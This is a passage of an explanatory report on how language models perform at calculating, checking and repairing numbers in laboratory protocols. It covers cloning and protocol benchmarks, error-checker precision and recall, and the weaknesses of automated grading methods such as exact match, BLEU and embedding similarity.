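Kimi K3 gained 31.5% of its missing credit, and the three GPT-5.6 models gained between 19.6% and 22.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 had nearly the same average, but Kimi K3 was well ahead after ten attempts because its answers varied more. Sivakumar and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol followed the protocol's exact constraints more closely, while Kimi K3 produced both weaker answers and more complete ones.

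These gains are an upper limit, because they depend on using the rubric to pick the best answer, and a scientist doesn't have the rubric. Someone who picked at random would still average 59.2% with Claude Opus 5. Taking the highest of ten scores can also inflate the result, because it favours attempts that the grader happened to mark generously.

A scientist would do better to compare the numbers in several answers than to pick one answer at random. If seven answers list 11 µL of primer and three list 10 µL, the disagreement shows which line to recalculate. But comparing answers won't reveal a mistake they all share, such as failing to account for the salt in the protein stock.

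### What the scores show about numbers

The BenchBench-Protocol score mostly measures judgement. Sivakumar and colleagues sorted the tasks by main intent, the type of work with the most weight in the rubric.

| Main intent | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checking a plan | 38 |
| Interpreting a measurement or result | 35 |
| Troubleshooting | 29 |
| Record-keeping | 23 |
| Specifying or adapting a procedure | 14 |
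| Calculation | 6 |
| Proposing a follow-up experiment | 4 |

The six calculation tasks are scored mainly on the numerical answer and its derivation. Together they make up 4% of the benchmark, so they can change a model's overall score by at most four points. Claude Opus 5 could have scored 59.2% overall with either full marks or no marks on these tasks. Its 12-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to come from them alone.

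Numbers probably matter in many of the other tasks too. A plan that a model is asked to check may contain a wrong dilution, and adapting a procedure to a new sample size usually means recalculating volumes. But the overall score also gives credit for explanations, controls and records, so it can't be converted into an error rate for the numbers.

The field closest to recipe-writing is the preparation of media, buffers and other reagents, where Claude Opus 5 averaged 60.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.5%. This field has only four tasks, from two protocols, which is too few to show whether models are better or worse at recipes than at other laboratory work. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5 runs from 45% to 76%, and those limits are probably just its averages on the two protocols.

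Sivakumar and colleagues report that models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but worse when the answer depended on an expert's sense of the most likely cause or the best approach. This may explain their weaker results in troubleshooting and adaptation. Singhal gives examples of failures, such as treating a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it isn't, or converting a measurement into a result without considering calibration.

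Mistakes like these lead to set-up errors. For example, if an instrument reads a DNA sample as 100 ng/µL but 40% of the signal comes from contaminating RNA, the sample contains only 60 ng/µL of DNA. A scientist who needs 60 ng of DNA should add 1 µL. A model that uses the uncorrected reading will recommend 0.6 µL, which contains only 36 ng.

In *Benchling envisions vibe coding cutting R&D app development time* (Buntz, 2026), Nicholas Larus-Stone, Benchling's head of AI, also says the test is narrow because it asks models only one type of question and doesn't give them the software that would normally connect them to a laboratory's data and tools. That software could supply missing inputs, such as the measured concentration of a stock solution.

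Models scored higher on another Benchling test, which Anthropic used in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5. The model has to extend a protocol found online, and it can run code and search the web. Claude Opus 5 scored 78.4%, Claude Mythos 5 68.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 62.3%. The questions differ from those in BenchBench-Protocol, so Claude Opus 5's higher score doesn't show that running code helped.

### When two choices have to work together

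Cloning experiments are a stricter test of whether the parts of a plan are compatible. In cloning, a scientist cuts and joins pieces of DNA, usually to make a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can copy. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 65 cloning tasks.

In 50 of the tasks, the system receives a description of the plasmid to make and the sequences of up to eight starting plasmids. It writes a protocol, which a simulator carries out step by step. The protocol passes only if every step works and the last one leaves a single product with exactly the right sequence. The other 15 tasks ask the system to decide which DNA an experiment needs. A program grades these answers, sometimes together with a model.

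GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 30.6% overall and 27.0% on the simulated protocols. The other systems scored between 8.6% and 22.2% overall. With ten attempts at each of the 50 protocol tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 36 at least once but only two every time. A scientist could make better use of repeated attempts here than on tasks graded with a rubric, because a simulator can show which protocols produce the intended plasmid.

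The simulator records the first error that stops each protocol. Across the eight systems, 3,450 attempts failed, 2,431 of them (about 70%) because of primer design. Only 24 failed because the product had the wrong sequence. The systems often chose primers that matched the right stretch of DNA but were unsuitable for the reaction.

One common problem is pairing PCR primers that need different annealing temperatures. Both primers share a tube, so they have to work at the same temperature. By the simple formula, the 20-base primers from earlier, with ten and 14 G or C bases, should anneal at 55 and 63 °C. At 63 °C the first primer will bind poorly, and at 55 °C the second may bind in the wrong places. Removing two G or C bases from the second primer would lower its annealing temperature to 55 °C. A system that checked each primer separately would miss the mismatch.

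The 70% is an upper limit on how often such mismatches stopped a protocol, because the same category includes primers that stick to each other, fold up on themselves, exceed length limits or contain long runs of one base. The simulator also uses fixed rules, and some pairs it rejects might give enough product in a real tube. But it stops at the first error, so it can't show how many later steps were also wrong.

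A similar failure appeared in the tasks about deciding which DNA to make. In one, two related pieces of DNA each needed the same kind of repair. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol repaired the first in every attempt, but no system repaired the second in any attempt. Sivakumar and colleagues found that in most failures of this type, the system made the change the scientist asked for but missed another that the experiment needed. A model makes the same kind of mistake when it changes the reaction volume but doesn't adjust the primer.

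### Amounts of DNA

BenchBench-Cloning gives no measure of whether systems choose the right amounts. A protocol passes if it makes the right sequence, and none of the reported types of failure concerns quantities or molar ratios, the relative numbers of molecules. In the laboratory these also have to change when the DNA changes. A common way to join an insert to a plasmid uses three insert molecules for each plasmid molecule. Longer DNA weighs more per molecule, so the mass of insert is

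mass of insert = mass of plasmid × 3 × (length of insert / length of plasmid)

At a 3:1 molar ratio of insert to plasmid, 50 ng of a 3,000-base plasmid requires 50 ng of a 1,000-base insert. If the scientist switches to a 3,000-base insert, the required mass rises to 150 ng. A model that updates the sequence but leaves the mass at 50 ng has changed the ratio to 1:1. The reaction may still work, but probably less well.

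*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that scores the volumes of DNA and reagents in a routine cloning step. The model writes a program that makes a pipetting robot join pieces of DNA. Scoring software checks that the program runs, that the volumes are correct, and that the robot uses the right reagents and incubation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores in all ten runs. Nine human experts averaged 20%, although some of their errors were in programming rather than biology.

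The researchers also tried this on a real robot with an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high. An assistant gave the model the instructions for a commercial kit, photographs of the robot's deck, the position of each ingredient and the starting concentrations of the DNA. The model had to calculate every volume itself. When a program would not run, the assistant showed the model the error message and asked for a correction, but otherwise changed nothing. All three experiments produced DNA with the correct sequence.

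Those error messages concerned things like plate names and commands for the robot's gripper. A wrong volume that the robot could still pipette would not have triggered one, so the model got the amounts at least close enough without that kind of help. The task was easier than most in BenchBench-Cloning because the kit specified how to join the DNA and supplied materials known to work together. The three successes also don't show how precise the volumes were, since a reaction with somewhat too little insert can still produce enough correct plasmid to sequence.

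## Can models find and correct a wrong number in a written procedure?

One multiplication shows that the enzyme line in the JoVE protocol for PCR supplies less enzyme than the protocol recommends. It is harder to tell which number is wrong, because the error could be in the volume, the stock concentration or the recommended range. Either doubling the volume of enzyme or using a stock ten times as concentrated would bring the amount into the range. The protocol alone doesn't show which correction is right, but the supplier's recipe points to the stock concentration.

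A model that checks a procedure can detect that something is wrong without locating the mistake, or locate it without finding the right value. Some benchmarks require only a yes-or-no answer, while others require a corrected procedure, so their scores can't be compared directly.

### How researchers make a perturbed protocol

Most of these benchmarks use perturbed protocols. Researchers usually change only one thing in each procedure and keep the original, so they know where the error is and what it replaced. Ivanov's BioLP-bench (2024) was an early test of this kind.

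The new value has to be wrong enough to spoil the experiment, but not absurd. Changing a settling time from 30 to 40 minutes makes no difference, and any model would notice an annealing temperature of 600 °C. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an incubation temperature changed from 37 °C to 4 °C. Many procedures include an incubation at 4 °C, so a model has to work out from the context that this one needs 37 °C.

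Whether anyone can find the error from the text depends on where the number came from. If someone changes the 15 mL of salt stock in the earlier buffer to 150 mL, a model can recalculate the volume from the concentrations. It can compare a conventional value with what it remembers of other protocols. But if a value was found by trial, the text may contain nothing to check it against. If the *Fritillaria* protocol gave 60 °C instead of 66 °C, a reader without the researchers' data would have little reason to suspect an error, even though the test would then detect the wrong plant.

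### Flagging the faulty step

In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to check laboratory procedures. BioPRM reads the aim of an experiment and the whole procedure, then estimates how likely each step is to be wrong. It also sorts errors into four types: a wrong action, a wrong material, a wrong parameter, or a wrong state, which means the step needs something the earlier steps have not produced.

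The test set has 2,649 short procedures with 11,701 steps. Of these steps, 1,342 are faulty. The most common fault is a wrong parameter, which occurs in 563 of the faulty steps.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because most steps are fine. A program that called every step correct would be right 88.5% of the time, slightly more often than the OpenAI model GPT-6-luna, which scored 88.3%. Shao and colleagues therefore also report precision and recall:

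precision = faulty steps flagged / all steps flagged

recall = faulty steps flagged / all faulty steps

GPT-6-luna had a precision of 41.29% and a recall of 56.64%. In other words, for every 100 faulty steps it found about 57 and missed 43, and it also flagged about 80 steps that were fine. The F1 score combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For GPT-6-luna, this gives 47.8%. A checker that flagged every step would find all the faulty ones in this test set, but its precision would be only 11.5% and its F1 about 21%.

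| Checker | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Sound steps flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.7 | 55.6 | 43.5 | 10.6 |
| GPT-6-luna | 41.3 | 56.6 | 47.8 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 67.2 | 50.6 | 57.7 | 2.7 |
| BioPRM | 85.0 | 70.3 | 76.9 | 1.6 |

BioPRM did much better than the general models, but it had trained on 22,423 procedures from the same sources, with errors that the team had introduced in the same way. The general models also had to answer with a single digit and no written reasoning, so they might do better if they could work through the numbers in writing.

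Wrong numbers were harder for BioPRM than wrong actions. Its F1 was 66.11% for parameters, compared with 84.57% for actions and 71.89% for materials. Only state errors were harder, at 60.00%. BioPRM got credit only if it flagged the step and named the right type of error. The training data had more than twice as many parameter errors as action errors, so a shortage of examples can't explain the gap between them. A more likely reason is that a wrong action often clashes with the steps around it, whereas a wrong temperature or time may be normal in another procedure. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their multiple-choice questions, where models did best on operations and struggled with parameters.

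### What false alarms cost

Shao and colleagues also asked the models whether each procedure as a whole contained an error. GPT-6-luna wrongly flagged 43% of the sound procedures and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 50%, even though none had more than seven steps. BioPRM flagged 9%.

Every false alarm takes time to check. Recalculating a derived value, such as the 15 mL of salt stock, takes a minute. Checking a flagged annealing temperature may take an afternoon, because the only way to be sure is to run the reaction. A scientist who trusts the checker may also replace a correct number with a wrong one, and one who has already dismissed ten false alarms may well ignore a warning about a real error.

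The problem would probably be worse in ordinary use, because errors should be rarer than in the test set, where about 11.5% of the steps are faulty. Suppose 100 of 10,000 steps are faulty and the checkers keep the same error rates. GPT-6-luna would find about 57 of the faulty steps but also flag about 830 of the 9,900 sound ones, or roughly 15 false alarms for each error it found. BioPRM would find about 70 faulty steps and raise about 160 false alarms. Most of its flags would still be wrong, but that rate is tolerable for someone checking an expensive experiment.

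Other models err in the opposite direction. In Liu and colleagues' error-correction task, the model has to say whether a protocol step is right or wrong, but it does not have to correct the step. About half of the test items are faulty versions, which a language model made by changing a small detail, such as a number. The official scoring program treats an error as the positive result (*Memory Is Not Always Needed*, 2026), so recall is again the share of errors that a model finds.

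GPT-4 Turbo was right about 80% of the steps it flagged, but it found only 16% of the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. It found 51% of the errors, and 70% of its flags were right. These scores cover all kinds of changes, not just numbers, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

A model can correctly flag a procedure as wrong without finding the error. In a second version of the task, models had to explain their reasoning, and another language model judged whether the explanation was valid. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on this measure, with only 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39%. For example, a model might correctly flag a buffer with 150 mL of salt stock but blame the pH. A scientist who followed that advice would adjust the pH and still have ten times too much salt.

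Asking for reasoning also made most of the models flag more steps. QwQ-32B's recall rose from 54% to 89%, but its precision fell from 66% to 59%. It raised about 61 false alarms for every 100 faulty steps, up from 29.

### Working back from a failed experiment

Scientists often look for a wrong number only after an experiment has failed, and the way it failed can help identify the number. For example, the annealing temperature in a PCR may be too high if the reaction gives no product, or too low if it gives several unwanted products.

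*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) includes a 125-task test called ProtocolQA2. Experts inserted an error that would clearly ruin the result, such as a different incubation temperature, into published protocols and some of their own unpublished ones. The model receives the altered protocol and a description of what went wrong, and has to name the cause in its own words. The prompt asks for only one error, because models otherwise tend to list several possible changes. A long list would often include the right answer, but the scientist would have to test each suggestion.

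The results are on a leaderboard, Edison Scientific's *ProtocolQA2*, with runs from January to March 2026.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 53.6 | 61.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 47.2 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.0 | 41.6 |

Even the best system missed more than a third of the errors, although it was told that there was an error and what harm the error had done. With 125 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the order of the top models is uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute's *LABBench2* is a re-run of the benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as grader. GPT-5.2 with tools scored 44.7% in it, close to the leaderboard's 41.6%. Newer models would probably do better.

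An earlier version of the test, ProtocolQA, was multiple-choice. Li and colleagues ran newer models on its 108 public questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 83% right, compared with 79% for human experts and 53% for GPT-4o, the best of the 2024 models. Part of the difference from ProtocolQA2 comes from newer models and easier protocols. But the answer options, which a scientist with a failed experiment doesn't have, also make the error much easier to find. A model that would never have suspected the incubation temperature may recognise it as the error when it is listed as an option.

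### Putting the right number back

LabCompiler is a system that turns written protocols into instructions for laboratory robots and people. It checks each protocol first, because a robot would follow a wrong number exactly. To test this check, Li and colleagues built a benchmark in which models must repair a faulty protocol without answer options.

The main part of the test has 2,000 perturbed protocols, 500 for each of four types of error:

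- **Replaced parameter or reagent:** 37 °C becomes 4 °C, or one chemical becomes another that won't work.
- **Deleted step:** the protocol leaves out an operation that a later step depends on.
- **Vague instruction:** "add 500 µL of PBS", a common salt buffer, becomes "add an appropriate amount of buffer".
- **Conflict between steps:** the protocol prepares one number of samples and later uses reagents for a different number.

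Each model gets two scores. The first is the percentage of protocols for which it names the right type of error, even if it doesn't say where the error is. The second is for its repairs: a full repair earns two points, a repair with a minor flaw earns one, and a protocol that is still wrong, or wrong in a new way, earns none. Two language models grade each repair, and the average is converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

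| Inserted error | Claude Opus 5, type named (%) | Claude Opus 5, repair | GPT-5.6 Sol, type named (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced parameter or reagent | 79.4 | 61.2 | 72.6 | 52.6 |
| Deleted step | 78.4 | 38.9 | 79.6 | 39.0 |
| Vague instruction | 47.4 | 25.3 | 48.2 | 26.8 |
| Conflict between steps | 54.4 | 56.2 | 48.4 | 55.3 |

Claude Opus 5's repair score of 61.2 includes credit for partial repairs, so the share of protocols it fully repaired could be lower than 61.2%. For example, fixing 45% completely and another 32% partially would give about the same score. At least 38% of these protocols still had a flaw after the repair.

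The first category comes closest to testing wrong numbers, but it also includes wrong reagents, and Li and colleagues do not report separate scores for the two. If general models resemble BioPRM, which did somewhat worse on parameters than on materials, their scores for numbers alone would be a little lower than those in the table.

Conflicts between steps also often involve numbers. Unusually, both models' repair scores for these errors were higher than the percentage they named correctly. One likely reason is that the rest of the protocol contains the information needed for the repair. If a protocol makes enough PCR mix for 20 tubes and then fills 23, a model can correct the amount of mix even if it calls the problem a wrong parameter rather than a conflict.

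Vague instructions had the lowest repair scores because the text often no longer contains the answer. A model can't infer 500 µL from "an appropriate amount of buffer" unless another step gives the total volume. It can guess, but the graders compare its answer with the original. The best response might be to ask the user for the volume, but that would probably get no credit because the protocol would still be vague. Models may also have overlooked many of these errors because sound protocols are often vague too, such as when they say to dry DNA "briefly".

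All 2,000 protocols contain exactly one error, so the benchmark does not measure how often these models would change a protocol that was already correct. GPT-6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5 raised many false alarms in the BioPRM test, so such unneeded changes could be a serious weakness in practice.

### Checking the repair before accepting it

LabCompiler does not accept the first repair a model suggests. It works in a loop:

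1. The model looks for suspicious passages and proposes a version of the protocol with as few changes as possible.
2. A checking stage compares this version with the original. It tests whether the repair has solved the problem, whether the steps agree with one another, and whether the rest of the protocol is intact.
3. If the new version fails, the model gets the original, its own attempt and the reasons for the failure, and tries again.
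4. After 12 failed attempts, the system marks the protocol as unresolved.

If the available evidence doesn't settle a question, the system is supposed to leave it for a person instead of making up a value.

Li and colleagues tested the loop on 400 of the protocols, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The average repair score was 40.9 for a single pass with the same instructions and 47.0 for the full loop. The loop helped most with the errors that tend to involve numbers. The score rose by 9.1 points for replaced parameters and reagents and by 10.4 for conflicts between steps, but by only 3.3 for vague instructions and 1.7 for deleted steps. This makes sense because a second look can reveal that two volumes don't agree, but it can't recover a volume that is no longer in the text.

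The system can also keep a memory of past errors. LabCompiler built this memory by trying to repair 400 other perturbed protocols, comparing its attempts with the correct versions, and writing general notes on what errors to look for and how to fix them. For example, one note might be that a stock volume should always match the final concentration. The language model did not change, and the team froze the notes before the test. The table shows scores averaged over the four types of error.

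| System | Type named (%) | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 50.8 | 35.9 |
| LabCompiler, no memory | 66.9 | 46.9 |
| LabCompiler, notes from 200 examples | 72.5 | 50.1 |
| LabCompiler, notes from 400 examples | 77.6 | 54.0 |

For replaced parameters and reagents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's repair score rose from 35.0 alone to 54.0 with LabCompiler and 63.9 with the full memory, only slightly above the 61.2 that Claude Opus 5 scored by itself. The loop and the notes brought a weaker model to about the level of a stronger one. They might help Claude Opus 5 too, but this was not tested.

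The notes probably help partly by showing the model what kinds of errors this benchmark contains. Even with them, the checking stage can still miss errors. Li and colleagues say that "verified" means only that a protocol has passed the system's own checks, not that it would work in a laboratory. Some of those checks are fixed rules, but others depend on the language model's judgement. If the model wrongly treats an enzyme as active at 4 °C, it may miss the error in the first step and again in the second.

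### Do inserted errors resemble real ones?

Li and colleagues also collected unintentional errors from protocols by student teams in iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. Experts looked for mistakes in the protocols, wrote corrections, and kept 259 cases.

| System | Repair score, inserted errors | Repair score, student errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 35.9 | 39.5 |
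| LabCompiler, no memory | 46.9 | 45.8 |
| LabCompiler, full memory | 54.0 | 55.5 |

The scores for the two kinds of error are close. The notes came only from inserted errors, yet they improved the repair of student errors by 9.7 points, compared with 7.1 for inserted ones. This is fairly good evidence that inserted errors resemble at least some of the mistakes people make. But the experts kept only cases that had one clear main error and a clear correction and that fit the same four categories. The comparison therefore leaves out messier mistakes, which are probably harder to repair.

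Models may find their own mistakes harder to detect than errors inserted by researchers. An inserted error usually conflicts with the numbers around it, because the researchers change only one value. If a protocol calls for 150 mL of salt stock but still gives a final concentration of 150 mM, a simple calculation exposes the error. When a model makes a mistake early in a calculation, the later numbers often follow from it and so are consistent with it.

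In the earlier protein dilution, for example, a model that mistakes the 20 µM stock for 2 µM will add ten times too much of it. But that volume is consistent with the wrong stock concentration, so a checker that recalculates only the dilution will find nothing wrong. To find the error, it has to recalculate the stock concentration from the 1 mg/mL and the molar mass, which it can't do if the finished procedure only says "2 µM stock".

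A model may also miss a mistake for the same reason it made the mistake. If it wrongly assumes that the magnesium chloride in the bottle is the dry salt, it will probably assume the same when it checks. In BenchBench-Cloning, no system repaired the second of two pieces of DNA that needed the same change, so asking the same system to review its plan might not have helped much. A different model, or a program that recalculates every volume from the labels on the bottles, would be less likely to repeat the mistake.

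The way researchers insert errors may make this difference larger. Shao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used language models to write the faulty versions. A model that deliberately writes a wrong value will choose one it would classify as wrong, and another model with similar knowledge may easily detect it. A model's accidental errors are values it treated as correct. The human experts who wrote the ProtocolQA2 tasks could also draw on mistakes they had seen in the laboratory.

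Some mistakes that models make are much more like inserted errors. If a model doubles a PCR's volume but not the amount of primer, the protocol's steps conflict. LabCompiler repaired this type of error best, scoring 72.4 with its full memory. Checking a model's procedure for conflicts is therefore probably worthwhile, even if the checker misses errors that are consistent throughout.

Procedures written by models can also contain several errors at once. LabCompiler's perturbed protocols have exactly one error each, and only 32 of the 1,304 faulty procedures in the BioPRM test have more than one. A checker that stops after the first error would do well on these benchmarks but still leave a model's procedure unusable. A more direct test, which none of these benchmarks includes, would have models write procedures from scratch, have scientists mark every wrong number, and measure how many of those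 numbers a second model finds.

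## Do graders catch numerical errors?

Grading a benchmark answer is usually easier than checking an unfamiliar protocol, because the grader has a reference answer or a rubric to compare with. The grader can still accept wrong numbers, which makes models' scores too high, or reject correct ones, which makes the scores too low. Which error is more common depends largely on the scoring method.

### Scoring a single number

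The simplest grading method is exact match, which accepts an answer only if its text is the same as the reference. It rarely accepts a wrong number, but it also rejects many correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that, on open-ended questions, exact match accepted none of 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of 115 correct ones. A looser rule, based on whether one text contains the other, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

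For numbers, a program can instead accept anything within a margin t of the reference:

|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ t

With a 1% margin, the program accepts any answer from 14.85 to 15.15 mL for the 15 mL of salt stock in the earlier buffer. The program also needs a rule for units, which matters more than the size of the margin. The table shows how three scoring rules treat five possible answers.

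| Answer | Exact text | Number within 1%, unit ignored | Converted to mL, within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mL | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 14.9 mL | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| 0.015 L (the same volume) | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| 150 mL (ten times too much) | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 15 L (a thousand times too much) | rejects | accepts | rejects |

A grading program that ignores units can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. If the reference answer is 50 mL, it rejects 0.05 L, which is the same volume, and accepts 50 L, which is a thousand times too large.

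Percentage margins also work badly for temperatures, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. A 1% margin on 37 °C is 0.37 degrees, but on the same temperature in kelvin (310.15 K) it is 3.1 degrees. A fixed margin in degrees avoids the problem.

A grading program must find the number in an answer and read it correctly before comparing it. In Atta-Duncan's study of rewritten word problems, the prompt required a final line with a number and a unit, but no particular number format. The scoring program could read 14940 and 1.494e4, but not 1.494 × 10⁴, the usual way of writing scientific notation. On the 1,000 problems that used this notation, Mistral Small 4 scored 0.5% and GPT-OSS-20B scored 1.7%. After Atta-Duncan converted the notation and ran the same program again, they scored 99.6% and 98.8%. The three Qwen systems' scores rose from 14–35% to 89–99%.

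Anyone who saw only the first set of scores would have concluded that these models can't add large volumes. A score near zero on an easy task is a good reason to read some of the answers. If a program misread only 5% of a model's answers, the error would be much harder to notice, because the score would still look plausible.

A correctly formatted answer can still have the wrong value. Mistral gave a length of 36.3 metres as 3,630 metres. The answer followed the requested format, so a program that checked only the format would have accepted it.

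Multiple choice avoids these problems because the program only has to compare the chosen option with the right one. But it can only catch a wrong number that is among the options. If a model calculates 150 mL and the options are 10, 15, 20 and 25 mL, it will recalculate because its result isn't listed. In a free answer, it would have given 150 mL. An option marked wrong may also be a value that would work, as in the settling-time question, even though Liu and colleagues report that experts checked every wrong option in the BioProBench test set.

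### Comparing the wording of whole procedures

A procedure has many numbers and no single right wording, so benchmarks often score its similarity to a reference text. BLEU, a measure developed for machine translation, calculates what fraction of the answer's words also occur in the reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and penalizes answers that are shorter than the reference.

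Suppose the reference is "Incubate at 37 °C for 30 min". If a model writes "Incubate at 4 °C for 30 min", six of its seven words match, as do four of six pairs, two of five triples and one of four sequences of four:

BLEU = (6/7 × 4/6 × 2/5 × 1/4)^(1/4) = 0.49

The answer "Keep at 37 °C for half an hour" means the same as the reference, but its BLEU score is only 0.35, lower than that of the answer with the wrong temperature. In a procedure of several hundred words, changing one number would barely affect the score.

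BioProBench includes a task in which models write whole protocols, and Liu and colleagues added two kinds of measure to improve on BLEU. The first compares keywords. A program called KeyBERT extracts the 64 most characteristic keywords from the reference (K_ref) and from the model's protocol (K_gen). The score combines precision and recall:

keyword precision P = |K_ref ∩ K_gen| / |K_gen|

keyword recall R = |K_ref ∩ K_gen| / |K_ref|

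keyword F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here |K_ref ∩ K_gen| is the number of keywords that the two texts share. The second kind of measure compares steps. An embedding model turns each step into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

Sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

and it reaches 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. A reference step counts as covered if at least one step in the model's protocol has a similarity of 0.7 or more:

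step recall = reference steps with a match of at least 0.7 / all reference steps

Step precision does the reverse and gives the share of the model's steps that match something in the reference.

Suppose a model copies a ten-step protocol word for word but changes one incubation from 37 °C to 4 °C. Keywords are mostly names of reagents, equipment and techniques, so the number may not be among the 64. Even if "37" is one of them and drops out, the two lists still share 63 keywords, and the F1 is 98%. If the protocol also uses 37 °C in another step, "37" may stay on the list.

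Step recall is unlikely to do much better. The altered step has the same verb, sample and duration as the original, so its similarity will probably stay above the 0.7 threshold and step recall will remain 100%. If the similarity fell below 0.7, step recall would be 90%, the same as if the model had left the step out. Either way, a reader couldn't tell from the score that the temperature was wrong.

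Embedding models are generally poor at representing quantities. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 of them, including all-mpnet-base-v2, which BioProBench uses. It compared short phrases such as "5 meters" and "8 meters" and checked whether phrases for closer quantities had more similar vectors. The best model got 75% of these comparisons right, where guessing would give 50%. BioProBench's model got 72%, and it placed 2.5 litres closer to 7.5 litres than to 3 litres, probably because the text looks more alike. Larger and newer models weren't clearly better. Training a simple correction on top of the vectors raised average accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

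Opitz and Michail did not test temperatures or whole protocol steps, so their results don't show how similar the vectors for the 37 °C and 4 °C steps would be. But a number is a smaller part of a whole step than of a two-word phrase, so it probably affects the vector even less.

Liu and colleagues report that step recall and step precision agree with expert judgement better than the keyword measures do. That is plausible, because they catch missing steps, the most common failure. The best model covered only 43% of the reference steps, and the team's own agent covered 62%. But a measure can be good at finding missing steps and still give almost no information about whether the numbers in the other steps are right.

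### Comparing the inputs of each step

An earlier benchmark came closer to checking the numbers. O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues (2023), in *BioPlanner*, had GPT-4 turn 100 published protocols into pseudocode, a simplified form of computer code. Each step became a function with named inputs, or arguments. An incubation might become

incubate(sample = "cells", temperature = "37 °C", time = "30 min")

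A laboratory scientist checked the pseudocode line by line and corrected 41 of the protocols. The most common mistake was a number without a unit. The models in the test then had to choose the functions and fill in the arguments themselves.

This format separates the temperature from the rest of the sentence, so a program could take the 37 °C from the reference and the 4 °C from the answer and calculate the difference. O'Donoghue and colleagues instead checked whether the argument names were right and compared the values using BLEU and SciBERTScore, which measures cosine similarity using a model trained on scientific text.

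When GPT-4 had to predict the next step, its argument values scored about 88 out of 100 on SciBERTScore but only about 0.35 out of 1 on BLEU. The SciBERTScore result suggests that the values were nearly right, while the BLEU result suggests that most were wrong. Neither score measures what share of the temperatures or volumes would have worked. The benchmark compares arguments only when the model has picked the right function, so it doesn't score the numbers in any other step.

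O'Donoghue and colleagues warn that small details can change the outcome of a protocol, and that measures based on overlapping words or embeddings may miss small differences. They also describe how scoring could penalize sound answers. In one task, models had to pick the functions a protocol needs from a list that could include both "Mix" and "MixSubstance", which mean the same thing. A model lost credit if it chose the one from another protocol.

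*ProtoMed-LLM* (Yi, Lim and Yoon, 2024) dealt with such duplicates by giving every model the same fixed list of actions, such as Transfer, Centrifuge, SetTemp and Wait. Dilution is a single action on the list, partly because calculating dilutions can introduce mistakes. This makes protocols easier to compare but may hide the numbers that models are likely to get wrong. A model can write "dilute to 500 nM" without working out that this takes 5 µL of stock.

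Yi and colleagues' main score comes from another language model, Llama-3, which compares each answer with a reference and rates it from 1 to 5 on six criteria: coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance, precision and coverage. None is specifically about quantities. "Precision" refers to exact terminology, and "consistency" to factual agreement with the reference, which could include the numbers if the grader compares them. In most of the tests the reference was GPT-4's own version of the protocol. If GPT-4 had copied a volume incorrectly, a model that copied it correctly could lose points. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the reference may not be accurate.

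Llama-3 was chosen as the grader after several models compared a piece of pseudocode with itself. The correct score was 5, and Llama-3 came closest, averaging 5.00 on all six criteria. But a grader that gave 5 to everything would have done just as well. A more informative test would have changed 37 °C to 4 °C in one of the two copies and checked whether the score went down.

### When two graders agree

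Newer benchmarks give the grader a rubric written for each question. BenchBench-Protocol uses GPT-5.6 Terra as its grader. To find out how much the scores depended on that choice, Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 of the 149 tasks with the same instructions. The two graders gave the same score of 0, 1 or 2 in 81.2% of cases and were within one point of each other in 99.95%.

With Claude Opus 5 as the grader, the average score rose by 0.057, from 0.414 to 0.471 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% interval for this increase is 0.038 to 0.078, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the paper's main text reports no significant difference between the graders. The increase hardly affected the ranking, since only models with nearly equal scores changed places.

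As a grader, Claude Opus 5 raised the score of its own answers by 0.106, more than it raised any other model's. The increase tended to be larger for models that already scored well, perhaps because good answers contain more borderline points on which a lenient grader can give credit. This may explain the result better than a preference for its own style.

None of this shows whether either grader checked a calculation. The earlier PCR mix for 20 reactions needs 11 µL of each primer, but an answer might give 10 µL. If the rubric only requires that the answer "scales the reagents and includes 10% extra", both graders may read a sensible explanation and give full credit, agreeing perfectly on the wrong grade. If the rubric lists "11 µL of each primer", both can catch the mistake without doing any arithmetic.

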